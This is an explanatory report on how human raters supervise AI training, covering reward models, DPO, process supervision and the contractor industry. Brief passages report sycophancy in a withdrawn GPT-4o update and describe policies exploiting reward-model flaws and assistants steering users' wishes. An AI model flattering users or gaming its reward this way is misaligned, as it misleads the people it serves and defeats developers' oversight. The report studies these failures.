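# Supervising AI Training with Human Raters: Current Methods and Their Limits

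## How people's judgments train an AI system

Human raters are people whom AI developers pay, or ask, to judge an AI model's outputs. The developers then train the model on those judgments so that it produces more of what the raters approved and less of what they rejected. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of the manner people now expect from a chatbot comes from it.

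Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues documents rather than acting as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. The training text contained the right answer many times, but the model needs further training to give it reliably. Part of that training can use examples of good answers, but much of what people want from an assistant, such as clarity, tact or a sensible length, has no formula that a computer could apply. People can recognise these qualities when they read an answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts their judgments into a numerical score.

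A prompt is the text a model receives, and an output is what it writes in response. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A reward is a numerical grade for an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more probable. An overseer is whoever judges the model's behaviour during training. Here the overseers are people, sometimes with tools to help them.

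### From demonstrations to a reward model

In the standard pipeline, raters first write demonstrations, which are good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them token by token. This produces a starting model that answers questions in roughly the right form.

The starting model then produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the best, a choice called a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one themselves. For example, a rater who could not write a decent sonnet can still tell which of two sonnets is better.

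Reinforcement learning consumes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single score. Nobody tells it what the score should be. It has only the comparisons, and the bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, then

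$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model scores one output at 1.2 and another at 0.2. The formula converts the gap of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first output. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks the first output, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and the training step widens the gap a little. If the rater picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the step narrows the gap a little, with about 2.7 times the force because the forecast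 was further off. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the forecasts fit the raters' choices about as well as the reward model allows.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. A gap of 1 means that raters would choose the first output about 73 times in 100, but it doesn't measure how much better that output is. The gap could be the same whether the output is slightly better in a way that most raters notice or far better in a way that a quarter of them miss.

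### Training against the scores

People do not read or rate the outputs in the last stage. The policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, generates an output for a prompt. The reward model scores the output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of outputs.

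This creates a difficulty. The reward model has fitted its scores to comparisons between outputs of the starting model, or of something close to it, and those are the outputs on which its scores deserve trust. As the policy changes it begins to write things that no rater ever compared, and some of them may score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it began. For prompt $x$ and output $y$, the quantity that training maximises is on average

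$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ is a number that the developers choose. The second term is the drift penalty. Researchers usually call it the KL penalty, since its average is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give a further reason for it: without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer and lose its variety.

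The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the worked example, the two outputs have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If the starting model wrote them equally often, then with $\beta$ at 1 the trained policy favours the first by 2.7 to 1, or 73% to 27%, the same split as among the raters. The odds rise to 7.4 to 1 with $\beta$ at 0.5, and to about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta$ at 0.1. A weak drift penalty can thus make the model produce the first output rather than the second almost every time, even though more than a quarter of raters did not prefer it.

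The same algebra that gives the best policy for a set of scores can be worked backwards to find the scores a policy implies. This allows a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues named direct preference optimization, or DPO. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an output's implied score is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable the policy makes that output than the starting model did. The extra term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Putting the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula turns the loss from the worked example into a loss on the policy itself. Developers can then train directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently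 ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO keeps the drift penalty because the starting model is part of the formula. In the original tests, on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. Lambert interprets later comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning does slightly better, and says many developers use DPO anyway because it is much simpler to run. Both methods start from the same comparisons, so the raters' task is the same and their mistakes reach the policy either way.

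### From game clips to ChatGPT

The idea of learning a reward from human judgments predates chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to modern neural networks, testing it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to score well on that model.

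On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policies close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward function. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari policies improved substantially on most games, but the Q\*bert policy never got past the first level. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. The backflip demonstrated the method's purpose better than the games did, because there was no obvious formula for rewarding it.

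One failure in those experiments has shaped later practice. In one variant, the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, with a computer standing in for the rater. On Pong, the table-tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies went on without end. The reward model had learned part of the task from early play but had no data on later play. The remedy is to keep collecting judgments on the outputs of the current policy or a closely related one. These judgments are called on-policy data.

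Five years later OpenAI applied the full pipeline to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors. The training data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning stage. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

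Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

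These judgments are of the same kind that the model was trained on, so it may have merely learned the preferences of forty people. Ouyang and colleagues brought in raters who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not just fitted individual quirks. It is weaker evidence that the model had not fitted tastes or blind spots that both groups shared, since the new raters came from the same vendors. The reward model predicted about 72% of its training raters' choices. Those raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model had little room to score much higher.

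The instructions that raters received also affected the model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that pattern. InstructGPT followed the preferences of its contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers whose prompts made up most of the data, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups represented humanity. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it said that it had used the same methods with slight differences in how it collected data.

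### Automatic checks and what they leave to people

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from a model of human preferences, which is no longer typical. Since late 2024, developers have drawn a growing part of the reward from programs that check whether an answer is right, a method that Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, if a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final answer and give a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against unit tests, which compare its results with known correct ones.

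The first open recipe of this kind, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, used about a million examples of instructions with good answers, about a million preference pairs, and only some 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek made automatic checks central to training its R1 model of January 2025, with long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A final stage combined the checks with reward models based on preferences, for general use. Lambert reports that post-training, which is all training after the initial training on text, has used more and more computing since then, especially in its reinforcement learning stages. Because a correct sum is harder to fake than a pleasing answer, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty and no longer limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

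Human raters now make a smaller share of the comparisons as well. In the open recipes that Lambert surveys, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of AI feedback, in which a strong model replaces the rater and chooses the better output. Leading companies do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the judgments behind the best-known models still comes from people.

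Developers still rely on human judgment for tasks that a program cannot check. Lambert contrasts summing primes with explaining opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and there is no single string for a program to match. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, gave harder cases in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024): judging which of two responses is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm over a long series of actions by an AI agent. Developers would not want to settle the last question by letting events play out. Leike thought developers could still pay people to answer such questions at the time, because raters could usually tell whether a chatbot's response was any good, but he did not expect that to last.

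People also decide what automatic checks test for. Lambert gives the example of a short function that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The function passes all three of its unit tests and earns the full reward, but it recomputes the same values so often that finding the fiftieth number would take tens of billions of steps. It would lose reward for this only if someone had written a test for speed. DeepSeek and several other developers also add a small reward for reasoning that stays in one language, because users prefer it, although switching languages doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong.

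People also evaluate finished models. On Arena, a public platform, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the response they prefer. Lambert credits the preference stage of Tülu 3's training with a substantial gain on tests of this sort, while the stage with automatic checks mainly improved skills such as mathematics. A developer who trained a model on the checks alone would have little reason to expect it to win more votes.

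## Choosing what to ask raters

The InstructGPT contractors wrote and ranked answers. Developers can also ask raters to score an answer, correct it in writing, mark a bad sentence or judge each step of an argument, and they can count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models such feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set has two options in a comparison, while in a demonstration it contains every answer the rater could have written. A choice from a larger set can give more information, but it takes the rater longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

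### Writing an answer or choosing one

Writing a demonstration from scratch can take raters longer than comparing finished outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), raters working on Reddit posts took an average of 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary and 61.5 seconds to choose the better of two.

Comparing two outputs is easier than writing one. A writer has to find the facts, put them in order and phrase every sentence, and a failure at any of these spoils the answer. A rater comparing two outputs only has to notice a difference that matters. This advantage shrinks when the outputs are long and close in quality. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to compare pairs of long answers about documents, and each choice took about seven minutes. One such answer is rarely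 better than the other in every respect, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately. On a hard question of fact, comparing may save very little effort, because a rater who can't work out the answer can't tell which of two confident outputs is right.

A choice between two outputs yields at most one bit of information, or about one bit a minute at the pace of the Reddit raters, and less if the rater is partly guessing. The written summaries averaged 41 tokens, or about 13 tokens a minute, and imitation trains the policy to reproduce every token. Much of that detail is incidental, because a summary in different words could have been just as good. A demonstration also contains no bad answer, so it doesn't show the policy what to avoid.

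Developers therefore tend to use demonstrations early, to teach a model a format or kind of task it can't yet do, and comparisons once the model produces outputs worth choosing between. Lambert also points out that comparisons work best on outputs from the current model (on-policy data), so developers have to collect them on a schedule that fits the training run. Demonstrations come from people, so they don't become outdated as the model changes.

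*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward functions that might describe what a person wants further than demonstrations can. A demonstration only places one behaviour above the alternatives from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including two mediocre ones from different starting points. Chatbot raters nearly always compare outputs for the same prompt, so they use only part of this advantage. The proof also doesn't account for the time raters need or the mistakes they make. In a simple simulated example in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), comparisons were more informative than demonstrations about an erratic person's goals, but less informative about a reliable person's. A demonstration amounts to picking one option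 out of many, which conveys a lot if the person chooses well, but a choice between two options is safer if they choose badly.

The output a rater prefers can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and one output says 1988 while the other says 1979. The right answer is 1989, so a rater may reasonably choose 1988 because it is closer. Lambert notes that a model can learn from such pairs, since the choice still favors the better answer. But the reward model's training data records only which output the rater preferred, so if truth matters, raters need to be asked about it separately.

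### Scales, scores and thumbs

In most comparison interfaces, raters indicate how much better the preferred output is. Lambert describes a common five-point scale and an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters cannot declare a tie.

| | Five-point scale | Eight-point scale | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 1 (much better), 2 (slightly better) | 1 to 4, from far better to barely better | A |
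| No preference | 3 (about the same) | Not offered | None |
| B preferred | 4 (slightly better), 5 (much better) | 5 to 8, from barely better to far better | B |

A choice among five options can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, and a choice among eight can carry 3, compared with 1 for a binary choice. Anthropic's team still reduced its eight-point ratings to binary labels before training its reward model, as many others have done, because the Bradley–Terry formula takes only a winner and a loser. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one, and the label can't record a tie.

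The difference matters because weak preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers again. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better". These figures come from 75 comparisons in all and could easily shift. The researchers thought the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, and tested their models on the strong ones alone. This makes the data cleaner but discards the close calls, which become more common as both outputs improve.

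Developers have found several ways to keep information about how strongly a rater prefers one output, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of them. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on the strength of the preference. For example, when the reward model scores the preferred output one point above the other, the loss is 0.31 whether the rater's preference was slight or strong.

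- Meta's Llama 2 team tried subtracting a margin from the gap, from 0 for "negligibly better" up to 3 for "significantly better". With a margin of 3 the loss rises to 2.13, so training pushes the scores much further apart.
- In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, the researchers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. A strong preference gives a loss of 0.94 and pulls three times as hard as a weak one.
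- Other developers convert each level to a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. Training then aims for a gap of about 2.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by intuition and have to pick them again whenever the scale changes. Their method instead learns the thresholds while training the reward model, such as the gap in scores at which "slightly better" becomes "better". The resulting reward models matched or beat the older methods on most tests. About 85% of the time, they predicted the strength of a preference to within one level, which is a forgiving standard. The method also can't correct for a slight preference that the rater would reverse three days later.

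Raters can instead score each output by itself, for example from 1 to 5. Unlike a comparison, a score can show that both outputs are bad. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater is equally strict with both outputs. Lambert reports that developers usually train on relative judgments and keep scores as supplementary information. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated output for a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

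A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user is the easiest rating to collect, because the user is already reading the answer. The user rates a single output and gives no reason. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, can use these ratings directly, without a second output to compare. The ratings help a developer learn what pleases people in ordinary use, over more topics than hired raters could cover. They are a poor guide to accuracy. Training on them contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

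### Corrections, critiques and marked passages

Raters can explain what is wrong with an output if they are asked for written feedback instead of a choice between two outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, raters read a model's summary and described its faults in a sentence or two. A language model then wrote several revised summaries using this feedback, a second model selected the revision that best followed it, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate that revision. The raters reported that their feedback covered every important fault in 92% of cases. Most of the feedback concerned missing content.

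The advice took 182.5 seconds to write, only 13 seconds less than a complete summary, so for short texts a rater may as well write the answer. Critiques are more useful for long outputs, where two sentences can identify a fault that would take an hour to fix by hand.

Getting raters to write useful corrections can be difficult. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, at first had raters correct the wrong steps in a model's solutions. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is little use to a model that writes from left to right. Others followed the reference solution even when the model had begun a different but valid method. The team also had no easy way to measure agreement between raters' corrections, and it dropped the task.

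Marking passages is less work for raters than writing answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters highlighted three kinds of errors in long answers: irrelevant or incoherent text, false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. Another team had needed about 15 minutes to write an answer. Raters also agreed more on the marks than on the comparisons, which the researchers attributed to more concrete definitions.

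CH-Wang and colleagues collected far more training data with little extra effort from raters. Their raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. The whole task took only slightly longer than the choice alone (455 seconds versus 419), probably because the raters had to read closely either way. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite created a new pair in which the new version was preferred to the previous one, so one session produced about ten pairs instead of the one a plain comparison gives.

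Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above a model trained on the plain comparisons, with a wide range of 4 to 247 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a 169-point lead means winning about 73% of the time. The improvement came mostly from the rewriting. Training on just the first and last versions of each answer did nearly as well as training on every step between them.

Nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement, so the pairs record a model's interpretation of the raters' complaints. The raters also hardly ever highlighted exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences in taste, which is plausible when raters are marking what they like. The same disagreement would be worrying if they were marking false sentences, so developers who want factual errors marked would do better with a few well-defined categories.

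### Conversations and who should judge them

People usually ask more than one question in a conversation, so developers can have raters compare options for only the last reply or for every reply. If raters compare at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose, and each turn becomes a separate training example that includes everything said before it. A six-turn conversation then supplies six overlapping examples, so a few long conversations can make up a large share of the data. Raters also never see how the conversation would have continued from the replies they rejected.

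In this arrangement, the same person usually writes the messages and judges the replies. Lambert discusses whether different people should do these two jobs, a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Someone who has just expressed an opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it, and training on that preference would encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. But if the writer has to wait for another person to judge each reply, the conversation can't proceed in real time.

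Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this kind of bias in three sets of human comparisons. They measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often raters preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who judged | Overall | Unsound moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the role of the user (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
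| Real users of a public platform (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Raters in five countries, in a study of diverse values (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and often appropriate, since many users are right. The second column is more troubling because when a Chatbot Arena user made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, the more validating response won much more often than it lost. This fits Schulman's worry but does not confirm it, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, any of which could have produced the gap.

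Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the reply also has a drawback. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed with one another 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40% of the time on prompts adapted to a particular user's needs. The sample was so small that the 40% figure is only weak evidence. Agreement probably fell because an outsider has to guess what someone else would want. It would be sensible to have the writer judge whether a reply suits them and another rater judge whether its claims are true.

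### Marking answers and marking steps

The problem of a good result reached in a bad way is easiest to see in mathematics. Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms, and gives this solution, A:

1. The digit 6 appears on the top and on the bottom.
2. Cancelling the two 6s leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is invalid. The same step would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Another solution, B, uses the proper method of dividing both numbers by 16, but makes a division error and gets 1/3.

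| Feedback | What happens to solution A | What training then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 1/4 matches the stored answer | All of A, including the cancelling |
| Comparison with B | A rater who looks at answers picks A; one who looks at methods picks B | The winner as a whole, with its mistake |
| Rating | Perhaps 5 after a glance and 2 after a careful reading | Solutions like A, to the degree of the score |
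| User's thumb | Up, if the user only needed the answer | All of A |
| Critique or marked passage | The rater objects to cancelling digits, and a model rewrites the solution | The rewrite, if the model understood the objection |
| Demonstration | The rater ignores A and divides both numbers by 16 correctly | The rater's method |
| Step marks | Step 1 passes, step 2 fails, and the marking stops | Solutions in which every step is sound |

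Models can reach a correct answer despite a faulty step. In one solution that Uesato and colleagues published, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

A DeepMind team used grade-school math word problems to compare supervising each step of a solution with supervising only the final answer. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers labelled every step before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. They used the resulting 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, to train a reward model that scores each step. This is called a process reward model, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

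The methods hardly differed in final-answer accuracy. A policy trained to imitate solutions written by people got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and one trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% wrong. Uesato and colleagues then had people check the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. The reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of these solutions from the policy that imitated people and 19.8% of those from the other policy.

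The raters' step marks contributed less to this than one might expect. When a reward model was used to pick the best of 96 solutions from the imitating policy, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.5% with the process reward model and 4.4% with the outcome reward model. Raters disagreed about these solutions too often for that difference to be very meaningful. The outcome reward model's predictions also matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good results.

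Six months later OpenAI tried the method on a much larger scale and with harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a collection of competition problems. Raters labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. The team collected 1,085,590 labels, removed quality checks and unfinished work, and published the remaining labels as PRM800K. The published set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

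At first, the researchers had raters choose among several possible next steps, or write their own if all of them were bad. Raters spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions whose steps were reasonable but made no progress. The team then switched to showing complete solutions and ending the task at the first wrong step. This takes close to the same effort as judging a whole solution right or wrong, because a rater without an answer to check against has to look for a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong. It also provides more information. For a ten-step solution, a verdict of "right or wrong" gives at most one bit, while identifying the first wrong step, or finding none, has eleven possible results and can give about 3.5 bits.

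The process reward model chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the test problems, picking from up to 1,860 attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in training, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model instead of human raters to supply the labels, because human labels would have cost too much. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The team used its reward models only to select solutions, not to train a policy, so the study did not show how reliable the scores would remain if a policy were trained to maximise them.

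Uesato and colleagues recommend judging outcomes where a reliable and complete test exists, and judging steps elsewhere. A tutor needs sound steps, because a student who reads a faulty one learns something false. They also argue that judging steps can be safer. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction might learn to steer its users towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If raters judged each action by itself, the assistant would earn nothing from a later change in users' wishes. The experiments didn't test this argument, and it depends on raters understanding the steps. Few people could say whether one move in the layout of a computer chip is good, although the finished chip's power consumption is easy to measure. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

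### Step labels without raters

PRM800K was expensive, so efforts like it remained rare. Researchers soon began using a model in place of the rater. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to do this with fewer attempts. The program tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For a 16-step solution with eight attempts at each step tested, this takes about 32 attempts, compared with 128 for testing every step.

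Solution A shows the weakness of this substitute. Anyone who continues from "cancelling the two 6s leaves 1/4" will answer 1/4, so the program marks the bad step as correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested how well each could find the first mistake in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The model trained on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100. A model trained on 860,000 solutions that another AI had judged scored 46.5, and one trained on the same solutions with labels from repeated attempts scored 40.1.

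When the same reward models picked the best of eight solutions and were scored on the final answer, their ranking reversed, though all three were within a point of each other and none beat a majority vote. This test gives credit for right answers reached through wrong steps, which the researchers found were more common on harder problems. A reward model can therefore lose points for correctly giving such solutions low scores.

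Human labels soon lost their lead. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the AI judge and the repeated attempts agreed about where the error was, and a model of the same size trained on such data scored 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model merely prompted to look for errors, scored 87.9. Later methods need even less human input. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model checks each step many times and the researchers combine its verdicts, without needing a known answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge steps when rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution. Other researchers, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts, take step labels from formal verification tools, which check reasoning by fixed rules. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*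 (2026) cautions that automatic labels can still be worse than human ones.

Step scores have not replaced final-answer checks in training. A process reward model is itself a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can be biased and that a policy can learn to exploit its faults. A policy rewarded for each plausible step may learn to write plausible steps that don't lead to a correct answer. The method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions against one another, so fluent but mistaken reasoning can't outscore a correct answer.

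In several recent projects, people only audit labels that were generated automatically. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a system that writes software tests, for which researchers inspected 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search documents before they answer. Its researchers checked 50 full records of the model's work by hand and agreed with 84% of the automatic labels. In a second audit, a stronger AI model agreed closely with the labels on final answers but barely more than chance on intermediate reasoning. The reasoning labels depended on whether a passage added "new useful information", and the researchers attributed the disagreement to the subjectivity of that question.

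## Recruiting, instructing and checking raters

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgments of about 40 contractors. Four years later, its training projects could include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. A developer working at this scale can't meet its raters or read most of their work, so it relies on intermediaries to find them and on written rules and tests to keep their answers usable.

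### Who does the rating

The cheapest raters are crowdworkers, who pick short tasks from a list on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Language researchers have used them for almost two decades. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) recounts that Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that the combined judgments of non-experts could match those of experts on a range of language tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, paid Prolific workers the platform's recommended rate of $12 an hour.

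Contractors stay on a project for longer and work from detailed instructions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate alternative responses. Google buys similar work through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. According to WIRED, some of these contractors are "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate to join. Their ratings don't always become training data. Google told The Guardian that ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, in a statement reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

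Demand has shifted towards people with professional training. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, links this shift to a worry in the industry that training on general ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Business Insider (2026) reported that a spreadsheet that circulated among contractors on one OpenAI project had 439 rows of occupations, including commercial pilots, music directors and soil scientists.

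Developers sometimes use their own staff as raters instead, as Christiano and colleagues did for the robot backflips. People who designed an experiment know what it should reward, but they have little time for rating and may overlook the same problems.

Most contractors work for AI developers through a data company, which recruits them, pays them and sells their judgments. Scale AI owns a platform called Outlier, where people draft test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of outputs, according to Nieman Lab. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, then switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data because AI developers kept asking for them. In July 2026, The Information reported from a financial document that Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that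 build AI models, and about two-thirds went to contractors. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Snorkel AI, a smaller supplier, had raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

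Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the company told Dzieza that about 30,000 work in a given week. If that many people shared two-thirds of the half-year's revenue, they each earned a little over $500 a week on average. This estimate is rough because the headcount and revenue figures come from different months, but it suggests that few contractors work full weeks at close to the top advertised rates.

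### One purchase, from contract to delivery

Lambert describes how a developer buys comparisons, using the example of a contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks. The developer must first find a supplier. Good raters are scarce, so data companies can choose their customers, and they favour those with large budgets and well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Lambert also warns that some suppliers delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

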